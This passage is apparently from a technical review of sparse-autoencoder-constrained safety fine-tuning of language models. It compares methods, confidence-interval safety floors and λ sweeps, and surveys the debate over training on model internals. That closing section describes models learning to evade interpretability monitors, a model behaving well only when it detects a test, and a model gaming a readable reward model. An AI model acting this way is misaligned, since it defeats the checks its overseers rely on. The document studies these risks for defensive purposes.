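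In the last two rows, choosing the feature that best separated the examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A feature can therefore respond reliably to a concept without being a good way to produce it, and the same could be true of the features that SAILS selects.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low SAE scores partly to the published labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature may therefore score badly only because its label is wrong. Their experiment also adds one fixed vector at one layer, whereas a SAILS adapter combines 16 vectors and adjusts them to the input. None of the tests involved training a model to refuse.

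More recently, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAE features come close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Decoder directions can therefore steer well, and much of the earlier deficit probably came from how the features were chosen and labelled. This is encouraging for interpretable fine-tuning, but SAILS relies on the published labels and on the kind of activity-based selection that did not help in *AxBench*. A fair comparison would also apply the same supervised selection to the unlabelled directions.

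Several studies have tested SAE features as detectors. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs were worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on raw activations) at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines matched SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as identifying spurious correlations. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the same team report that the apparent advantages of SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

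The detection results matter more for A, which has to detect harm, than for B. SAILS and a frozen B both leave A unrestricted, so A can use any information in the activations that a linear probe could. A method that receives its input only through SAE features, such as one that learns a multiplier for each feature, would be more exposed to the weakness the DeepMind team found.

Changing an interpretable concept during training can also have little effect on safety. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) applied preventative steering with an SAE feature for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) while fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 base models on sycophantic answers. They hoped that a less sycophantic model would also refuse more harmful requests.

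In the largest model, the method reduced sycophancy by 53.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points, or five of 296. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1. To check whether the chosen feature mattered, Wang, Zou and Wu repeated the training with three random SAE features for each model. At low strengths, the chosen feature controlled sycophancy much better than the random ones. For refusals, random features sometimes did as well or better.

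The feature had a clearer benefit when a message urged the model to comply, for example by saying that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had reduced the largest model's refusals of such requests by 27.7 points, and applying the feature more strongly recovered 26.4 of those points. The random controls were also SAE features, so the study does not compare readable directions with raw ones, and each condition used only one training seed. The study does show why a developer should include random directions as controls before attributing a safety improvement to what a feature's label describes.

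Raw directions have often matched or beaten SAE features when both were used with simple methods, though better feature selection seems to close much of the gap. Neither finding measures how much safety a constrained adapter would lose.

### Three explanations of a cost

If repeated runs confirm that the penalty lowers safety, the reason will matter because each possible cause has a different remedy.

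The safety subspace may lack directions that refusal depends on. This is plausible because the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed most of the true features in synthetic data. To look for missing directions, a developer can take an adapter trained without the constraint and split its update BA into the parts inside and outside the subspace. The developer can then delete the outside part, retest the model, and compare the result with that of deleting a random part of the same size.

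If deleting the outside part reduces safety much more, the model was probably using directions that the subspace lacks. But the two parts were trained to work together, so deletion may also cause damage that separate training would have avoided. For firmer evidence, the developer could add the main outside directions to a frozen B and retrain A. If the missing directions were the cause, safety should recover, and adding the same number of random directions should help less.

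Another possibility is that the right directions are in the subspace but also carry unrelated content. A column that promotes refusal might also make the model worse at mathematics or cause it to decline harmless requests. Because the training data include harmless examples, the loss would penalize strong use of such a column, and some harmful requests would get through. Adding more columns would not solve this problem.

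A developer could test for entanglement by training one adapter with frozen SAE columns and another with frozen raw differences, scaling each until both models refuse the same share of harmful prompts, and then comparing over-refusal and capability. If the model with SAE columns over-refuses more or loses more capability, the SAE features are more entangled than the raw directions. If the two models do equally well, the readable features are not the cause of the damage. The side effects that O'Brien and colleagues found look like entanglement, but a philosophy feature did similar damage, so the size of the change could also explain them.

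The penalty itself may reduce safety, even if the subspace is good enough. The published formula also penalizes content unrelated to the adapter, which could damage the model's general understanding. If so, a frozen B should be as safe as a trainable one, and penalizing only the part of BA outside the subspace should keep drift low without reducing safety.

In the ablation, the same penalty appeared to improve safety from the ordinary start, which does not fit this explanation well. The gain may be due to chance, or the penalty may have made some answers incoherent and the judge may have counted them as safe. Fluency and capability scores for the penalized models would help distinguish these possibilities.

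| Explanation | Expected result with B frozen | Further result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing directions | Lower safety | Safety recovers when B gains the directions that free training used |
| Entangled features | Lower safety, or more over-refusal and lower capability | SAE columns do more damage than raw ones at the same refusal rate |
| Badly aimed penalty | No loss of safety | A penalty on the outside part of BA keeps drift low at no cost |

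More than one of these causes could be present. Freezing B is the most useful first experiment because it removes the penalty and keeps the constraint. If safety still falls, the problem is in the subspace, and the other tests can show whether it needs more directions or cleaner ones.

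## Choosing between safety performance and interpretability

Until someone runs those experiments, a developer has to choose a method without knowing how much the constraint reduces safety performance. The right choice depends on why the developer wants interpretability, because several uses do not require constraining the deployed model.

### What the interpretability is for

A developer auditing training data needs labels that correctly predict which passages activate a feature, but doesn't need to label the trained update. The first stage of SAILS gives a rough audit, since a label such as "numbered lists" near the top of its ranking would reveal a difference in format. The *AxBench* results suggest that SAE features are better suited to auditing data than to steering.

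To find out what a preference dataset rewards, a developer needs labels for the changes that training made, and must then undo some of those changes to see which ones lowered the loss. FSRL allows both, and Ferrao and colleagues used it to trace much of the smaller model's improvement to style. The developer can discard the adapter afterwards, so users never see the damage it does to the model's writing.

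Explaining a deployed model is harder, because the labels have to describe that model's final update and predict its behaviour. If a developer attributes the model's refusal to answer a harmless question about medication doses to a "medical risk" direction, they have to show that removing the direction changes the answer. The case for a constraint is strongest when the goal is to explain a deployed model, since an unconstrained update may have no short description in terms of features.

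Checking for hidden problems, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, also requires labels that predict behaviour and tools that training has not influenced. If a developer forces all changes into 16 labelled directions, finding the changes there reveals little, and a problem could still lie in A or in later layers.

Wang and colleagues recommend initialization-only for maximum safety and adding the penalty for applications "prioritizing interpretability over raw safety metrics". This advice depends on adapters with less drift being easier to understand, which they did not test. Ferrao and colleagues intend FSRL for diagnosis and ran their benchmarks mainly to check that the adapter had learned what the preference data rewards. The collapse in mathematics therefore matters less for their purpose than it would for deployment. However, full training does not cause the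 same collapse, so the adapter may be learning something different from what full training learns.

### A weighted sum or a safety floor

One way to choose between versions is to give each a score

J = wS + (1 − w)I,

where S is the safety rate, I is a measure of interpretability and w is a weight between 0 and 1. For Gemma-2-2B, let I be the estimated share of the starting subspace that B keeps, which is 57 per cent with initialization-only and 97 per cent with the penalty. The penalty gains 40 points of I and loses 1.6 points of S, so it wins unless w exceeds 40/41.6, or about 0.96. But nobody has established how much safety a point of subspace is worth, and a different measure of interpretability could move this threshold a long way.

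The sum also lets interpretability compensate for a large loss of safety. With w = 0.9, initialization-only scores 92.8. An adapter with a frozen B keeps 100 per cent of the subspace, so it would score higher even if its safety rate were 92.1 per cent and it gave more than twice as many unsafe responses as initialization-only.

Some reasonable compromises never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose three runs have safety rates of 97, 95 and 94 per cent and interpretability scores of 40, 60 and 95. The middle run scores higher than the safest one only if w, the weight on safety, is below 0.91, and higher than the most interpretable one only if w is above 0.97. No weight meets both conditions, so the middle run is never selected, even though it is the most interpretable run with a safety rate of at least 95 per cent.

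A safety floor avoids these problems. The developer sets the lowest acceptable safety rate in advance, rejects any version that does not clearly exceed it, and picks the most interpretable of the rest. A reasonable test is whether the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval lies above the floor. For an observed rate p on n prompts, the lower end of the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 100 per cent, is

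[p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the judge scored 500 responses per version, as the SAILS percentages suggest, 484 were safe with initialization-only and 476 with the penalty added. The lower ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 94.9 and 93.0 per cent. If the developer compares these lower ends with a safety floor of 94 per cent, only the initialization-only version meets it, although both observed rates are above 94 per cent. Both versions meet a floor of 92 per cent, so the developer would choose the one with the penalty, assuming it is more interpretable.

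The penalized version fails the higher floor because the test is small. At the same observed rate of 95.2 per cent, it would pass with about 1,500 prompts. If the judge scored all 3,297 test conversations, the lower end of its interval would be 94.4 per cent, and the same rule would select it. A developer who cares about interpretability should make the test large enough that a good constrained model can pass.

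These bounds cover only the sampling of prompts, so the developer still needs several training runs to measure variation between runs. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If ten versions each had a true safety rate of exactly 94 per cent and their results were independent, the chance of at least one clearing the floor would be about 22 per cent. The developer should therefore confirm the chosen version on fresh prompts, and should also set limits on over-refusal and lost capability.

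A developer might prefer a relative floor, such as a drop of no more than two points from initialization-only. The SAILS ablation cannot show that the penalty meets this standard, because the confidence interval for the drop extends to 4.0 points.

The rule also depends on what "most interpretable" means. If it means the least drift, a frozen B always ranks first, even if its labels are wrong. A better rule would accept a constrained version only if removing its labelled directions changes behaviour in the way expected from the labels. If no version passes this test, the developer gains nothing from the constraint and should deploy the safest version.

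### Why λ needs a sweep

The developer has to train with several values of λ to produce the versions to compare. Results from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* suggest that a value from another experiment may not suit a new task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task, using a fixed weight to balance a safety loss against a task loss. For each task, they looked for the range of weights that significantly improved task performance while keeping the decline in safety under control. The range was fairly wide for writing code and narrow for mathematics, and some tasks' ranges barely overlapped.

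Their weight balances safety against task performance, whereas λ balances the language-modelling loss against staying in the subspace, so the result applies to SAILS only by analogy. λ also has a scaling problem, because the SAILS penalty is a squared length. If one model's activations are twice as long as another's, the same λ penalizes them four times as heavily. The penalty averages over layers, so the layer with the longest activations outside the subspace has the most influence.

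The length of training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues tested four existing methods for preserving safety, and all weakened as training continued. With the most effective method, training on code raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 1.5 to 10.8 per cent after five passes through the data and to 25.0 per cent after 20. A developer should therefore compare values of λ at the training length planned for the final model.

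A practical sweep would increase λ about tenfold at a time and repeat the label tests at each value. If safety performance fell as soon as λ rose above zero, there might be no version worth choosing over the initialization-only one.

### Leaving the deployed model unconstrained

A developer who only needs to interpret the training data can train an ordinary model for deployment and an interpretable proxy, such as an FSRL adapter, on the same data. The constraint then doesn't reduce the deployed model's safety.

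The proxy is more informative about the dataset than about the deployed model, because the proxy and the deployed model may fit the same data differently. For example, Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the larger Gemma model lost its mathematical ability under FSRL because the features needed to fit the preferences are entangled with those needed for mathematics. If so, the problem is with the proxy rather than the data. A developer can test a conclusion drawn from the proxy by changing the data. If the proxy suggests that the data mainly reward formatting, the developer can give both responses in every pair the same format and retrain the ordinary model, which should then improve much less.

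Another option is to analyse the deployed model after ordinary training, for example by comparing its feature activations with the original model's on the same prompts. This also doesn't reduce safety performance. However, a short list of labels may not describe the change, and the original dictionary may fit the new model's deep layers poorly.

In RLHF, the developer can make the reward model interpretable instead of the language model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) build SARM by placing a pretrained SAE inside the reward model, so that the final layer computes the score from feature activations. Their 2025 preprint explains that SARM trains on ordinary preference pairs, without separate ratings for qualities such as honesty, and that each score can be traced to a small number of features.

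Suppose the final layer gives "declining a request" a weight of 2, "personal data" a weight of −1 and "numbered lists" a weight of 0.5. A refusal that activates only "declining a request", at 3, scores 2 × 3 = 6. An answer that activates "personal data" at 2 and "numbered lists" at 12 scores −2 + 6 = 4. The developer can see that the answer's score is positive only because of its lists, and can set the weight for "numbered lists" to zero, which lowers the score to −2.

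Zhang and colleagues report better alignment performance with a readable reward model than with conventional ones, so readability need not make a reward model worse. But a readable reward shows only what training encourages. The language model might raise its score by writing text that activates the "declining a request" feature without giving a useful refusal, and the language model's weights remain as hard to interpret as before.

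SAE features can also help to clean the preference data before RLHF begins. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models based on Llama models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs. They then trained an SAE on each reward model's activations and scored every feature by

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C).

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected responses, measured at the last token of each sentence, and C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 80 and 20 scores 60/200 = 0.3. Dividing by the totals prevents a very active feature from ranking high just because its activations are large, which can happen with the plain difference that SAILS uses.

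GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the highest possible rating. They used these features to score each preference pair by how much safer the preferred response looked than the rejected one. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs and retraining improved the reward model's safety score. Reversing the preference in a small number of the highest-scoring pairs substantially lowered the safety score but barely changed the score for ordinary chat. This is good evidence that the features identify examples that matter specifically for safety.

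They compared this with choosing pairs at random and by the difference in reward. A classifier trained on raw activations would show whether the SAE improves the selection or only makes it interpretable. The labels also need care. The top feature scores 0.59 and is labelled as content that promotes harm or discrimination. Since a positive score means more activity in preferred responses, the method would count this feature as a sign of safety. Either the published value omits a minus sign, or the feature responds to refusals that discuss harm as well as to harmful content.

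### The dispute over training on model internals

Some researchers object to any use of interpretability in training. Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's outputs and keep the tools that examine its reasoning for detecting misbehaviour. He expects a model trained with those tools to learn to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*).

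Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, takes the opposite position. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. If the training data contain correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate, ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the style. To estimate which features an example would strengthen or weaken, Goodfire multiplies each SAE feature's activation by the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient, then averages over the text. The developer could then keep the mathematics and discard the style.

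Both sides accept that simply training a model against a readable signal can teach it to evade that signal. Goodfire argues that better methods avoid this by not opposing what the data teach. In one experiment, it used a probe's output as a reward to train a model to hallucinate less. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so training could change the text that the copy processed but not how the copy represented it. Goodfire says the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of training. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one behaviour and is reported by the company itself.

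Goodfire acknowledges that using interpretability in training could make it less reliable as an independent check. It suggests using different tools for training and testing, such as SAEs for training and slower, more flexible methods for testing. It also concedes that these tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which would limit their independence.

Benson's *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) asks whether the company is managing these risks properly. One commenter replies that selecting parts of the gradient would solve the problem only if developers could interpret all of them correctly, because training would otherwise work through the parts they do not understand. This applies directly to SAEs, which leave part of every activation unexplained.

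Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on using model internals in training, but does not claim that developers should already do this with frontier models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason why behaviour should be an acceptable proxy and internals should not, and thinks the question is empirical. He expects an intervention to be most robust when the model has another easy way to fit the data, and to face much more pressure when the model can only do well by breaking it. He also worries more about probes that developers keep retraining during the run than about frozen ones, because repeated retraining may eventually leave nothing for a new probe to find.

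A commenter on Nanda's post replies that internals deserve special treatment because they are the last place to look. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations, a lack of warning signs could mean that the problem is gone or that it has become harder to see. The commenter also fears that companies will use a profitable method until someone proves that it hides problems. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many techniques, and that some may keep working when others fail. He adds that no one has shown interpretability to be a dependable test, so its value as an independent check is uncertain.

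Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models but describes a possible exception. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are updated in different ways. A reward could depend on someone's belief that a friend is suffering, for example, but change only their desires. Training would then put no direct pressure on the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads, though he admits that indirect pressure would remain. Current language models don't separate beliefs and desires this cleanly.

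Other writers have looked for conditions that would make the practice acceptable. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) accepts Yudkowsky's objection but suggests that some methods could correct many problems with negligible loss of interpretability. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that developers run their safety evaluations on a version of the model from before any training on interpretability.

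The objection applies to some constraints on safety fine-tuning more than others. The initialization-only method uses the SAE before training and adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't directly reward making the features look right. FPO and BLOCK-EM penalize changes in feature activations, which is much closer to what Mowshowitz opposes. A SARM reward model that stays frozen while the language model trains resembles Goodfire's frozen probe, because the language model can change its text but not the features used to score it.

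The SAILS penalty falls between these cases. It encourages the model to stay near labelled directions and does not penalise signs of misbehaviour, so it puts less pressure on the model to hide them. But if training requires a more general refusal direction and the penalty discourages new ones, a direction labelled "data privacy" could gradually take on that role. The label would then become less accurate while drift stayed low. Low drift is therefore weaker evidence of interpretability when the training loss rewarded it.

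Choosing λ by an interpretability score can also favour models that score well without being more interpretable, though this effect is much weaker than that of training on the score. Picking one of 15 finished runs provides at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits of selection, whereas a penalty acts on every training step. A developer can limit both effects by reserving some tests for the final check. These should include behavioural tests and probes on raw activations, because a second SAE would share many of the first one's assumptions. The developer should also run the reserved tests on an unconstrained model trained on the same data. If a problem appears only in the unconstrained model, the constraint may have prevented it or only made it harder to detect, and the developer should find out which before deployment.
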